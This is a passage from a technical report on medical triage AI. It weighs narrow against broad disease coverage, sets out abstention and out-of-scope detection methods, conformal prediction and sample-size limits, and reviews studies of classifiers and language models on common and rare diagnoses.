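and reports migraine at 91%. The findings are unusual for both conditions, but the calculation uses only the ratio between them. If they occurred in 1 of 100,000 migraines and 1 of a million tension headaches, the model would still report 91%.

Suppose that the same findings occur in half of all patients with a bleed in the brain, and that 4 in 1,000 headache patients have one. A model that included bleeds, with the rest split evenly between migraine and tension headache, would put migraine at 67%, a bleed at 27% and tension headache at 7%. With the values used above, a 27% chance of a bleed is far over the 1% threshold. The closed-set model puts migraine at 91%, but it assigns the entire 9% chance of error to tension headache, and mistaking one harmless headache for the other does very little harm.

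Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a model to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, the patient resembles those in the training data but the model can't distinguish between conditions, as when a cough fits a cold and bronchitis equally well. In novelty rejection, the patient differs too much from anyone in the training data. Most classifiers learn only how likely each condition is given the findings, which can reveal ambiguity. Detecting novelty requires a model of how common the findings are. In the headache example, such a model would estimate that only about 1 in 180 of the patients it covers has this combination of findings.

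The rarity of a patient's answers has to be interpreted carefully, because almost any full set of answers is rare. Twenty-five yes-or-no questions allow more than 33 million combinations, so a patient with an ordinary cold may give answers that no earlier patient gave. A novelty detector therefore has to compare the rarity of a patient's answers with that of typical covered patients' answers. It will still flag patients who have a covered condition but are unusual in other ways, such as someone with a cold and an old knee injury.

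Developers often treat low confidence as a sign that a case is unfamiliar, because every classifier already produces a confidence score. This assumes that models are less confident about conditions they have never seen. Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, cite evidence that deep-learning models are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. In their dataset of skin photographs, the 26 most common conditions made up about 80% of cases, and the other 199 made up the rest, some with only one example each.

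A system can run both checks and escalate if either one flags the patient, but some patients will pass both. *Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (2019) pairs covered conditions with uncovered ones that have similar findings. For example, it pairs actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by the sun, with melanoma. Joan passes both checks because her answers are typical of bronchitis, so the model gives that diagnosis a high probability and her case doesn't look new. Only more information would help, such as her answer to a question about her calf, or a rule that accounts for how often coughs like hers turn out to be something worse.

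### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a list of possible conditions and guarantees how often the list will contain the true one. A developer might take 999 past patients with known diagnoses, not used to train the model, and record the probability the model gave to each patient's true diagnosis. The developer sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 900th, which might be 4%. For each new patient, the system then lists every condition to which the model gives at least 4%.

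The list of possible conditions will contain the true one for at least 90% of new patients, because a new patient from the same population is equally likely to land at any of the 1,000 positions in the ranking, and the first 900 fall within the cut-off. This holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model produces longer lists. A triage system could answer when every condition on the list calls for the same level of care and escalate otherwise.

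Long lists can make the guarantee useless in practice. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) used the method to predict premature birth from the electrical activity of the womb. The lists contained the true outcome close to 90% of the time, as intended. But 72.7% of them contained both possible outcomes, so the system gave a definite answer in only 27.3% of cases.

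The guarantee is also an average over all patients. A doctor's predictions could hold for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, an example given in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019). The paper shows that no method can guarantee 95% for every individual without assumptions about the data, unless its predictions are too vague to use. A method that guarantees 95% for every group making up at least a tenth of patients will be about as vague as one that guarantees 99.5% on average over all patients.

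A developer can ask for a separate guarantee for each condition, but rare conditions have too few cases. A 90% guarantee requires at least 9 past patients with the condition, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99. With fewer, the method must put the condition on every list. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) reports that just above the minimum, the cut-offs are noisy and the lists are often far too long. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes the same conflict between short lists and reliable ones, and looks for a compromise.

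The guarantee doesn't hold for out-of-scope patients, because their true condition can't appear on the list. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* that the share of lists that include the true condition can never exceed 1 minus the chance of a new condition. If a model covers 26 skin conditions that make up 80% of cases, at most 80% of its lists can be right, whatever the developer's target. If the developer also set the cut-off using only covered patients, a 90% guarantee for those patients becomes about 72% for all clinic patients.

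Xie and colleagues add a "joker" to the list, which stands for any condition not in the data. To decide when to include it, they build on a method by Good and Turing, who estimated the chance that the next observation is of a new kind from the number of kinds seen exactly once. In the Hong Kong survey, more than 70 diagnosis codes appeared once among 40,984 diagnoses, so roughly 1 in 600 further diagnoses would have a code not yet in the data. Adding the joker restores the method's guarantee for patients from the same population, but not for a clinic with a different mix of patients. The joker also indicates only that the condition may be new, and a system that adds it to most lists will escalate most patients.

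### A clinic with 1,000 visits

A hypothetical clinic has 1,000 visits, of which 100 are outside the triage system's scope. The system's detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 20% of the other 900. The system therefore escalates 90 + 180 = 270 visits and keeps 730, of which 10 are out of scope. Clinicians receive 73% fewer visits, and two thirds of the visits they do receive are cases the model could have handled.

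The developer can make the same detector more or less sensitive. A more sensitive detector catches more out-of-scope cases but also flags more in-scope cases. This table illustrates the trade-off with invented rates.

| Out-of-scope visits caught | In-scope visits wrongly flagged | Visits escalated | Visits kept | Out-of-scope visits kept | Extra reviews per additional case caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
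| 70% | 5% | 115 | 885 | 30 | – |
| 80% | 10% | 170 | 830 | 20 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 20% | 270 | 730 | 10 | 10 |
| 95% | 35% | 410 | 590 | 5 | 28 |
| 99% | 60% | 639 | 361 | 1 | 57 |

Raising the share of out-of-scope patients caught from 70% to 80% takes 5.5 extra clinician reviews for each additional patient caught. Raising it from 95% to 99% takes 57, and at 99% clinicians review almost two thirds of all visits.

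The relative weights of errors and reviews in Chow's rule determine how many out-of-scope cases the system should try to catch. Most out-of-scope patients have something uncommon but harmless. If one in five has a serious illness, and missing it is as bad as 100 reviews, then missing an out-of-scope case is as bad as 20 reviews on average. Raising the share caught from 80% to 90% is then worthwhile, because it takes 10 reviews per additional case caught, but going on to 95% is not, because it takes 28. If every out-of-scope case were dangerous, even the step in the last row of the table would be worthwhile.

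The result also depends on how many patients are out of scope. In the Australian survey, 22% of consultations involved at least one problem outside the 167 most common. With 220 out-of-scope visits and the original detector, the system would escalate 354 visits and keep 646. Of the visits it keeps, 22 (3.4%) would be out of scope, up from 1.4%. A developer who measures a detector at one clinic therefore can't assume it will be as safe at another. Measured detection rates also depend on how closely the uncovered conditions resemble the covered ones.

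### Rare dangers and the size of a test

A detector that catches 90% of out-of-scope cases may still miss all the dangerous ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are out of scope, and that 95 of them have harmless conditions that look unusual while the other 5 have dangerous conditions that look like a cold. The detector could catch 90 of the 95 and none of the 5. If the system handled everyone except the 10 missed patients correctly, it would be right in 99% of visits.

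A badly chosen safety score can also hide misses. Gabriel and Olawuyi point out that Llama 3.1 8B downgraded 77 of 100 emergencies but scored 100% on the safety measure from the first version of their test. That measure counted an emergency as safe whenever the model did not keep the patient at the health centre, even if it recommended a referral later the same day.

Developers should therefore report misses separately for each dangerous condition, but this leaves few cases of each. Even if a system misses none of *n* emergencies, its true miss rate could still be well above zero. A system with a miss rate of *p* has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of missing none. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons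 apply the rule to reports of operations without complications when the sample exceeds 30 patients.

If a system misses none of 30 emergencies, its true miss rate could still be as high as 10%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes 300 emergencies with no misses, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. A single miss among 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

Only patients who have the dangerous condition count towards *n*. To find 300 with acute coronary syndrome, a developer would need between about 8,000 and 20,000 primary-care patients with chest pain. Finding 300 with cauda equina syndrome would take almost two million patients with back pain. Even a system that caught all 187 cases in the American military study could have a miss rate of 1.6%. Written test cases are an easier way to reach 300, but the rule applies only if the cases are a random sample of those the system will receive.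 Catching 300 textbook heart attacks is little evidence that the system would catch one in a patient whose only symptom is an aching jaw.

The limit of 3/*n* is a worst case, and a developer should not use it as the best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits can lead to bad decisions later. After 300 emergencies without a miss, the limit is 1%, but a Bayesian calculation that starts with every miss rate equally likely gives an average of 0.33%. Another common starting assumption gives 0.17%. If clinicians were known to miss 0.6% of the same emergencies, a developer who relied on the 1% limit would send the patients to clinicians for safety, even though the best estimate is that the model misses fewer. The paper recommends starting from what is already known about the risk, for example from similar systems, and accounting for the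 whole range of uncertainty in the decision.

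## Model experiments on coverage: what accuracy is gained by leaving conditions out

A longer list of conditions lets a model cover more patients but also gives it more wrong answers to choose from. Kannan and colleagues, from Stanford and the telehealth company Curai, were the first to measure this effect directly, by training models on lists of different lengths and testing them all on the same 39 diseases.

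### Adding a hundred diseases

The training data were the Stanford outpatient records mentioned earlier, with 103,989 encounters and 164 diseases. For each illness, software read the doctor's note from the first visit and kept only what a patient could have reported, on average about 15 findings present and 8 absent. The team treated an illness as over, and its diagnosis as settled, if the patient did not come back within 30 days. Some serious diseases can take longer than that to diagnose. In the American military study of back pain, the median cancer diagnosis came 31 days after the first visit.

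The first models covered only the 39 diseases in the test. The team then added 100 more, 20 at a time. The team's doctors picked diseases that are common in telehealth or that a doctor would want to rule out when considering one of the original 39. The test consisted of 45 vignettes from an earlier study of symptom checkers and 20,771 later cases from Stanford.

The model's top diagnosis was right in 49.6% of cases on average with the short list, and in 33% with the 100 extra diseases. Top-3 accuracy, the share of cases with the correct disease among the first three, fell by about one percentage point for every ten diseases added. Top-20 accuracy fell less, from 90.8% to 83.6%, so the correct disease usually stayed in the top 20 but moved down. A triage system that sets urgency from several likely diagnoses should therefore lose less accuracy than one that uses only the first.

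Neural networks did about as well as linear models, which add up a weight for each symptom. With 39 diseases, the linear model got 50.7% of the vignettes right and the networks 48% to 49%, while on the Stanford cases the best network was ahead by two points. A more complex model would therefore probably not have prevented the loss of accuracy. Some of the confusion may be unavoidable when patients' reports are the only information. A panel of twenty medical experts put the correct disease first in only 72% of the vignettes, even though they had laboratory results for some.

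No patient in the test had any of the added diseases, so a model that named one was always wrong. The results therefore measure how much accuracy the longer list loses for patients a narrow model already covers, but not how much it would help patients who have the added diseases.

Suppose the longer-list model is also right in 33% of patients with the added diseases. The short-list model is right in 49.6% of patients with its own 39 diseases and in none of the others, so it gives more correct diagnoses overall only if more than about two thirds of all patients have one of those 39 diseases (33 ÷ 49.6 ≈ 0.67).

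The way the team balanced its data probably also exaggerated how much accuracy is lost by covering more conditions. The team capped the number of examples of common diseases and repeated examples of the others, so a rare disease appeared about as often in training as a common one. A model trained this way will diagnose rare diseases too often. With realistic frequencies, it would mistake fewer cases of common diseases for an added rare one.

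### A narrow and a broad model compared

In the Australian survey, 34 problems made up half of primary-care work and 130 made up 80%. Suppose a narrow model covers the 34 problems and is right in 80% of those cases, while a broad model covers all 130 and is right in 70%. These accuracies are invented, but Kannan and colleagues' top-3 result suggests that adding 96 conditions would lower accuracy by about ten points.

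If neither model ever escalates, the narrow one is right in 40% of all cases (0.5 × 0.8) and the broad one in 56% (0.8 × 0.7). If both escalate every out-of-scope case and clinicians get all of those right, the narrow model does better, because it is wrong in only 10% of all cases (0.5 × 0.2) and the broad one in 24% (0.8 × 0.3).

Real systems fall between these extremes. Let *m* be the share of out-of-scope cases that a system fails to notice, and assume it is the same for both systems. Among 100 patients, the narrow system makes 10 + 50*m* errors and the broad one makes 24 + 20*m*, so the narrow system makes fewer errors when *m* is below 14/30, or about 47%. If an unnoticed out-of-scope case counts as ten ordinary errors, the totals become 10 + 500*m* and 24 + 200*m*, and the threshold drops to about 4.7%.

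| Out-of-scope cases missed | Narrow, equal weights | Broad, equal weights | Narrow, misses count tenfold | Broad, misses count tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 24 | 10 | 24 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 25 | 35 | 34 |
| 20% | 20 | 28 | 110 | 64 |
| 100% | 60 | 44 | 510 | 224 |

If the detector misses 10% of out-of-scope cases, the narrow model would be the better choice when those misses count the same as other errors, but the worse choice when they count ten times as much. The tenfold weight is a guess, since a few out-of-scope conditions can kill but most are harmless.

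Assuming that both systems miss the same share may also favour the narrow one. If the broad system detected every case outside its scope, the narrow system could miss no more than 28% of the cases outside its own scope with equal weights, or 2.8% with tenfold weights.

Narrowing also takes up clinicians' time. With perfect escalation, the narrow system sends 50 of 100 patients to a clinician and the broad one sends 20. The 30 extra reviews prevent 14 errors, or about two reviews per error prevented, which is worthwhile for a clinic that has the staff.

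### Ada Health's case for breadth

Ada Health, which sells a symptom app with a long list of conditions, argues in *The true cost of coverage* that short lists harm patients. Fortune (2024) reported that the app lists 3,600 conditions and covers 99.5% of everything that can be diagnosed. Medicine has described more than 11,000 conditions, so the percentage is presumably a share of cases rather than of conditions.

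Ada's argument rests on three patients. Samantha, a child, had a sore throat, fever and a rash. Her father checked her symptoms online and thought she had a common virus, but her doctor suspected Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels that can damage organs if treated late. Lisa, a student, had chest pain and breathlessness. Her tests came back normal, and she had been to the emergency room before a doctor asked her about stress and anxiety. Alyssa woke with a stiff, painful back that eased when she walked. She had ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. Diseases in its group take 5 to 14 years to diagnose on average, and Ada says the delay leads to repeated visits, unnecessary operations and lost work.

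A rule that sends feverish children with a rash to a doctor would have been enough for Samantha, even if the app could not name Kawasaki disease. So would an app that does not accept children and tells parents to ring a clinician. Lisa's anxiety is common, so a list chosen by frequency would include it unless the developer had left out mental health.

Alyssa is the hardest case for a narrow system. Nothing about her case was urgent, and her symptoms would have fit back strain fairly well in a model that covered only that condition. The model would probably have given her advice for a strained back, perhaps several times.

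These are a doctor's anecdotes on a page that also advertises Ada's product, and they do not compare patients who used broad and narrow apps. A study of eight apps with 200 vignettes comes closer to that comparison. *Patients’ Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment and Advice* reports that some apps excluded up to half of potential users for being too young, too old or pregnant, while Ada suggested a condition for 99.0% of cases. *Does an App a Day Keep the Doctor Away?* puts the accuracy of the suggestions at just over 70% for Ada, about 32% for Babylon and just over 82% for general practitioners.

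*Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* notes that Ada's own team led that study. Ada began as a tool to help clinicians diagnose rare diseases, so its makers did not start from a short list of conditions and extend it. Ada's broad coverage evidently did not stop it from doing well, but the apps also differ in many other ways.

Developers can defend a narrow model on the grounds that no list of diseases will ever be complete. Kannan and colleagues suggest that a model could learn a small number of diseases well, learn to recognise cases that are none of these, and indicate when it can't give a diagnosis. They also warn that accuracy measured only on the listed diseases will drop in use, because a patient may have any of thousands of others. The defence therefore depends on open-set methods that can detect cases outside the list.

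### Language models without a fixed list

Kannan and colleagues' models could choose only from a fixed list of diseases, whereas a large language model can name any disease in its training data. The average loss in the Stanford experiment, 0.156 points of top-1 accuracy per added disease, could not hold across the thousands of diseases that a language model can name. At that rate, a model that started at 49.6% would reach zero after about 320 added diseases.

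*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared eight Polish physicians with Doctorina, a consultation system for patients, and with four general-purpose language models. Doctorina coordinates several OpenAI models that question the patient and write the recommendation. The comparison used 150 invented patients with 127 different diseases among them. Each case began with a short complaint, and another language model then answered questions using the patient's file.

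| Respondent | Correct first diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% |
| Physicians | 57.0% |

The general models had only a one-line instruction to act as a doctor, and Doctorina's lead over Kimi K3 is within the margin of error. The comparison with physicians is less certain than the 25-point gap suggests. Each physician worked through 30 cases in a six-hour session, by text and without reference material. The reviewers could see whose answers they were marking, and several of the paper's authors work for Doctorina's maker.

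Even the weakest model was right in two thirds of cases, with no limit on which conditions it could name. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that accuracy falls steadily with each disease added to a model. However, the team drew the cases from the most common diagnoses in Polish health-service data, so the result is little evidence of how models do on less common conditions.

Diagnostic accuracy was also a weak predictor of good advice. In 23 cases Doctorina named the right disease but reviewers rated the tests or treatment it recommended below "good", and in 14 it named the wrong disease but both were rated well. The study did not score urgency, the most important thing for a triage system to get right.

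In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, by contrast, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. The solver begins with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests, and a second model releases only the findings the solver requests. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and another who objects to wasteful tests.

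MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3, solved about 80% of the cases, and 85.5% in its most accurate setting. Twenty-one generalist physicians, working without colleagues, books or the internet, averaged 20% on the 56 newest cases. o3 on its own solved 78.6%, so the general model already had the knowledge of unusual diseases. MAI-DxO mostly saved money, cutting the average bill per patient from $7,850 to about $2,400 at nearly the same accuracy.

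None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless illness, so the test could not measure false alarms. Nori and colleagues say they don't know whether the gains extend to everyday conditions. The solvers could also order scans and biopsies, which a triage app can't do.

### Common and rare diseases tested separately

*Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* (Dinc, Bardak and colleagues, 2025) shows how much those tests matter. The study gave 22 models 60 common cases and 104 complex ones, revealing the information in stages. From the history and physical examination alone, the best models got 98.3% of the common cases right but only 42.2% of the complex ones. With all the test results, the best model got 83.3% of the complex cases right. Two smaller models, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, got between 77% and 83% of the common cases right at the first stage.

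These models all date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably do better. The gap between stages is still informative because the same models closed much of it when given more information about the patient. A triage app has even less information than the models had at the first stage, since it can't examine anyone.

*Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) found the same pattern with one common and one rare disease. At every diagnostic stage, four models were right in 82% to 93% of cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease. For relapsing polychondritis, a rare inflammation of cartilage, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 32% to 71% once it had the examination and test results. Some errors came from diagnosing a common disease even though the model had identified clues to the rare one. Failing to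 use negative findings was a more prominent problem.

*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of small, medical and large general models. The team tested models on a sample of 2,000 published patient records, each reduced to a list of findings. All the diseases were rare by primary-care standards, but the team separated the "ultra-rare" ones, which affect fewer than 1 in 100,000 people, from the rest. The table gives the share of cases in which the first diagnosis was correct.

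| Type of system | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 7–41% | 0.7–4.6% |
| Five models trained for medicine | 36–47% | 3.6–7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4, three configurations | 41–50% | 16–22% |
| A program that matches findings to disease profiles | 31% | 26% |

Most of the small models came close to the large ones on the less rare diseases, but they nearly all failed on the ultra-rare ones, where medical training helped little. OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model, did slightly worse on both groups than Llama-3.1-8B, a general model of the same size and family. The matching program's 26% may be too high because its disease profiles and the patient records share sources. A stricter check put it as low as 5%.

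A small model answers only 4.6 of every 100 ultra-rare cases correctly, which is too few for abstention to make it useful. Even if it ranked its answers perfectly by confidence and gave only the top tenth, at most 46% of those would be correct. The only safe course is for it to hand over nearly all of these patients.

Models with specialised training did better in other studies. In *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025), two fine-tuned medical models with 7 and 8 billion parameters beat the best general model, ChatGPT, on every measure. The gains were largest on a score that gives uncommon diagnoses the same weight as common ones. Part of the advantage may come from learning the wording of the official classification's labels, which is useful for coding but wouldn't help a patient much. *A generalist medical language model for disease diagnosis assistance* (2025) reports that a medical model with 176 billion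 parameters outperformed its competitors on both common and rare diseases.

The effect of medical training also varies by field. *H-DDx* (2025) compared a medical model, MediPhi, with the general model it came from. MediPhi gained 3.4 points overall and 10.2 on blood diseases but lost 3.4 on infectious and parasitic diseases, a group that includes gastroenteritis and malaria. A small medical model in *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship* (2025) scored 14.8 points higher than the models it was compared with on rare blood diseases but seemed to have gaps in rare diseases of the kidney and urinary system. A developer who fine-tunes a model for primary care can't assume that the model will improve on every condition on the list.

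Kannan's group at Curai has since reversed the original plan. In *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale*, Schumacher, Naik and Kannan (2025) left the common diseases to a general model and trained a small one on 575 rare diseases. They generated simulated patients with an expert system descended from Internist-1 and QMR, then used language models to turn these cases into conversations for training. The small model suggests up to five rare diseases, and the general model selects which of them, if any, to include in the final list.

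With these suggestions, GPT-4o included the correct disease among its first five in 74.4% of cases, up from 56.8%. When GPT-4o generated its own list of rare candidates, the figure fell to 52.7%, so the gain came from the content of the small model's suggestions and not from a reminder to think of rare diseases. The simulated patients all had rare diseases, so the experiment did not measure how often the system would suggest one to somebody with a cold.

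Results from tidy cases may also be too optimistic. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) tested language models on rare diseases drawn from real clinical notes and found that the models did far worse than earlier studies had reported.

### Restricting a model that knows rare diseases

Leaving conditions out makes a classifier trained on clinic records more accurate on the conditions that remain. This is now a much weaker reason to narrow the coverage of large language models. However, none of these studies repeats the Stanford experiment with a language model, for instance by allowing it 39 diagnoses and then 139, so a smaller trade-off could still exist.

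Saving money is also a weak reason to use a small model. Running GPT-5 on the 1,514 notes in *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* cost a little over $40, or about three cents per note. But a hospital can run a small model on its own computers and keep the patients' data there.

The difficulty of testing is a much better reason to leave conditions out. Jiang and colleagues calculate that certifying 80% accuracy on even the tenth of ultra-rare cases where a model is most confident would take about 26,600 such cases. A general model may well diagnose these diseases well, but its developer has no practical way to show how reliably it does so. There are enough patients to test a model on twenty common conditions.

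The other good reason is that some diseases can't be confirmed from an interview, however well a model has been trained on them. Joan, for example, would need an examination or a scan to check for a lung clot.

Both reasons concern what a model may decide alone, and neither requires it to ignore diseases outside its scope. A developer could let a general model consider any disease and restrict only the conditions for which it may advise a patient to stay at home. Such a model could ask Joan about her calf, a question that would serve no purpose in a closed-set model trained on infections and asthma.

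The drawback of this design is false alarms, which the studies of rare and complex cases did not measure because nearly all their patients had something unusual. If a model suspected a clot in one of every ten people with a cough, a clinic would have 100 extra reviews for every 1,000 such patients, and very few of the 100 people reviewed would have a clot.

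## Model experiments on detection: can a system tell that a case is outside its scope?

A narrow triage system's success depends largely on the share of out-of-scope cases it fails to notice. Researchers have measured this share, mostly with simulated patients, skin photographs and written conversations.

Developers have six main ways to detect an out-of-scope case, and one system can use several of them.

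| Method | The system escalates when | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | the patient reports a red flag or belongs to an excluded group | a danger sign that the patient leaves out or that has no rule |
| Confidence threshold | the top diagnosis has a low probability | an uncovered disease that resembles a covered one |
| "None of these" class | an extra answer, trained on uncovered diseases, scores highest | a disease unlike the training examples for that answer |
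| Distance from the training data | the findings differ greatly from those of past patients | a rare disease with ordinary findings |
| Agreement between models | two or more models give different answers | an error that the models share |
| Stated uncertainty | a language model reports that it is unsure or asks for more information | a confident mistake |

### Rules written in advance

Fixed rules for red flags and excluded groups need no training data, so a developer can write one for a disease the clinic has never recorded. A clinician can also check the rules one at a time. But the rules miss anything the patient leaves out and any combination of symptoms their writers did not think of.

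Language models can now apply such rules to ordinary text. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.2 to work through the adult Schmitt–Thompson protocols for nurse phone lines. The system reads an intake note, selects one of 314 guidelines and answers all the yes-or-no questions in that guideline. Ordinary software then finds the most urgent question answered "yes" and returns its level of care, so the language model never chooses the urgency itself.

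This system chose the correct level of care from 14 options in 95% of 566 invented cases. GPT-5.2 was correct in 47% without the guidelines, and most of its errors were over-triage. With the right guideline in its prompt and a free choice of level, it was correct in 90%, so most of the gain came from having the guideline.

The publisher of the guidelines also wrote these cases, each to test one question. On vignettes from two earlier triage studies, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts thought those vignettes were too short to decide without asking the patient more questions. The system counts any finding the note doesn't mention as absent, so it treats a patient who was never asked about calf pain the same as one who has none. Joan never mentioned her sore calf, so the system would record that she had no calf pain.

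The system gives no level of care when the answer to every question is "no". These blank results made up over half of the errors on the set with 41% accuracy, and a clinic could send those patients to a nurse. On the other set, most errors were wrong levels of care with nothing to mark them as doubtful.

### Look-alike diseases

A confidence threshold is the easiest detector to add to a diagnosis model. The model ranks its diseases as usual, and the system escalates the case if the model's confidence in the top one falls below a cut-off. The Cedars-Sinai software applies a similar idea to urgency. A "none of these" class takes more work, because the developer has to collect cases of uncovered diseases and train the model to assign them to that class.

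*Open Set Medical Diagnosis*, another Curai study, compared the two methods. The team used an expert system that describes 830 diseases to generate patients with five to eight symptoms each. The model covered the 160 diseases marked "very common". For each of these, the team picked the uncovered disease with the most similar findings and kept all 160 of those diseases out of training. Another 160 diseases, chosen at random, supplied about 100 cases each as examples of "none of these".

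In a third method, the team used the same examples to train the model to spread its probability evenly when no covered disease fits. The table shows the share of covered cases that each version diagnosed correctly at three cut-off settings.

| Look-alikes wrongly accepted | Threshold only | "None of these" class | Trained to spread its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% |
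| 20% | 89.5% | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| 30% | 93.4% | 95.8% | 94.7% |

In an example with 1,000 patients, 200 have a disease the system does not cover. If the system is allowed to wrongly accept 20 of those 200, it makes 598 correct diagnoses with a threshold and 634 with a "none of these" class. The extra class spares clinicians about 36 cases at the same level of risk. Reducing the number of patients wrongly accepted from 60 to 20 removes 132 correct diagnoses, or about three for each additional patient caught.

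Almost all of the missed diagnoses are covered cases that the model escalated needlessly. In a related experiment that combined models from four simulated hospitals, one run at the 10% setting wrongly rejected 23.5% of covered cases and misdiagnosed only 0.5%. Telling the 160 diseases apart was evidently much easier than recognising a patient who had none of them.

An uncovered disease is hard to detect when it resembles a covered one, as with melanoma and actinic keratosis, one of the study's pairs. A model that covers keratosis but not melanoma has learned what patients with keratosis report, and a patient with melanoma may report much the same, perhaps a new rough spot on the forehead. The model then gives keratosis a high probability, and the patient's findings are close to those of past patients. A cut-off strict enough to reject this patient would also reject many people who do have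 keratosis. A broken toe would be far easier to catch because it resembles nothing on the model's list, but missing it would do much less harm than mistaking a melanoma for a keratosis.

Some of the wrong diagnoses in the study had probabilities near 100%. A simulated newborn with Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands, was diagnosed with viral pneumonia at 99% probability, although adrenal insufficiency was among the findings. A woman with muscle rigidity and jaw pain from tetanus was diagnosed with whiplash at 95%. One of the versions trained to spread its probability correctly rejected both cases as outside its scope, but it also rejected a child with impetigo, a common skin infection that it was supposed to cover.

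The team deliberately made the test hard by choosing uncovered diseases that each closely resembled a covered one. A clinic's uncovered patients would be easier to detect on average. But the test was also easier than real practice in one way, because the simulated patients reported their symptoms in the expert system's own vocabulary, which real patients don't use.

### Skin photographs and the long tail

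Google researchers studied the same problem with real patients' cases. In 2020, Liu and colleagues published a classifier for 26 common skin conditions. Guha Roy and colleagues then used 14,427 of the same remote-dermatology cases, from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, to look for ways to detect the 199 rarer conditions among them. They used 68 of the rarer conditions for training, 66 for tuning and 65 for the final test, so none of the rarer conditions in the test had appeared in training or tuning. The test included 1,192 cases of the common conditions and 937 of the rarer ones.

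The main measure was the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen uncovered case gets a higher "outside" score than a randomly chosen covered one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

The method based on distance from the training data did worst. The network describes each case with 512 numbers, and this method measures how far a new case's numbers lie from the typical values for each covered condition, allowing for how much those values vary. Describing that variation takes more than 260,000 values, and the team thought some covered conditions had too few cases to estimate them. In *Evaluation of Various Open-Set Medical Imaging Tasks with Deep Neural Networks*, Ge and Wang (2021) compared other detectors, including one based on distance and one that runs the network repeatedly with random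 parts switched off. They concluded from many of their results that current techniques do not handle unknown inputs well enough. They also separated unseen conditions within a specialty from unrelated images, such as a photograph of a household appliance. A detector's success at rejecting unrelated images is weak evidence that it would reject an unseen condition, such as an unfamiliar rash.

Guha Roy and colleagues' own method improves on the "none of these" class. A single extra class has to stand for tattoos, insect bites and spreading cancers all at once, which have little in common. The team instead gave each of the 68 rare training conditions its own output, next to the 26 covered ones, and trained the network with a two-part penalty they called the hierarchical outlier loss:

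total penalty = −log(probability of the exact condition) + 0.1 × −log(total probability of the correct group)

The two groups are "covered" and "uncovered". For an uncovered training case, the network can lower the second part of the penalty by giving more probability to any of the rare conditions, even the wrong one. After training, the system adds up the 68 rare outputs and uses the total as its "outside" score. For example, rosacea was a test condition with no output of its own. Given a case of rosacea, the network might assign 25% to eczema and 8% to each of seven rare conditions. Eczema would be the most likely single answer, but the rare conditions would add up to 56%, enough for the system to escalate the case.

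| Detector | AUROC | Accuracy on covered cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training data | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| Plain confidence | 72.1% | 69.1% |
| One "none of these" class | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| A separate output for each rare condition | 78.3% | 75.6% |
| The same, with the two-part penalty | 79.4% | 74.0% |
| Mixed group of five networks | 83.0% | 76.3% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered the AUROC to 71.3% and accuracy on covered cases to 50.5%, presumably because the network learned to separate the two groups but became worse at telling individual conditions apart. The AUROC also depended on the number of rare conditions in training. It was 73.1% with 17 conditions and 77.4% with 34, and it was still rising slowly at 68. Records of rare diseases are therefore worth keeping even if there are far too few to train a diagnosis, because they help a model learn what an uncovered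 case looks like.

The best detector averaged the scores of five networks. Three were first trained on everyday photographs and two on unlabelled pictures of skin, so they tended to make different mistakes.

### What a false positive rate of 61.4% means for patients

Even this best detector had a false positive rate of 61.4% at a true positive rate of 95%. *Open Set Medical Diagnosis* never states whether covered or uncovered cases count as positive, but it counts a false positive when the model accepts an uncovered case. A reader who thinks of the detector as an alarm would instead assume that a false positive is a covered case flagged as uncovered. The two readings have very different consequences, and the table works out both for the study's test cases and for 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have an uncovered condition.

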